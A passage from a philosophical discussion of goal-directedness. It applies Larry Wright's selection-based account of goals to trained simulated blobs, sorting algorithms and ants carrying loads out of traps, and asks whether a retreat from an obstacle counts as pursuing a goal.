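On Larry Wright's account, a system's goals depend on what its behaviour was selected for. By that standard, the trained blobs could have the goals of staying intact and moving on, but not of attracting other blobs. The 20 blobs from the random search would have no such goals, even if they behaved identically.

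### Does the obstacle cause the retreat?

Sortedness in the sorting lists falls even when nothing is in the way, and under bubble or insertion sort a fall never gets a number past a wall. The trained blobs change direction when they hit an obstacle, which can help them get past it. But the target was part of the training program, and nothing in a finished blob represents it. We can say that an obstacle made the blob turn, but not that the blob gave up progress towards something it was pursuing.

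The ants' retreats depend on the obstacle. On open ground they mostly head for the nest, but in traps they spend more time moving away from it, because they can only leave a cul-de-sac by moving away from the nest.

On its final run out of a cul-de-sac, a load is like the car on the mountain road, which retreats only if we measure in a straight line. But the groups travelled more than six times as far as they needed to, so they must often have moved backwards even along the route. The straight line also matters more here than sortedness does in a list, because newly joined ants pull towards the nest. When the load moves away from the nest, it moves against a force that some of the carriers are exerting.
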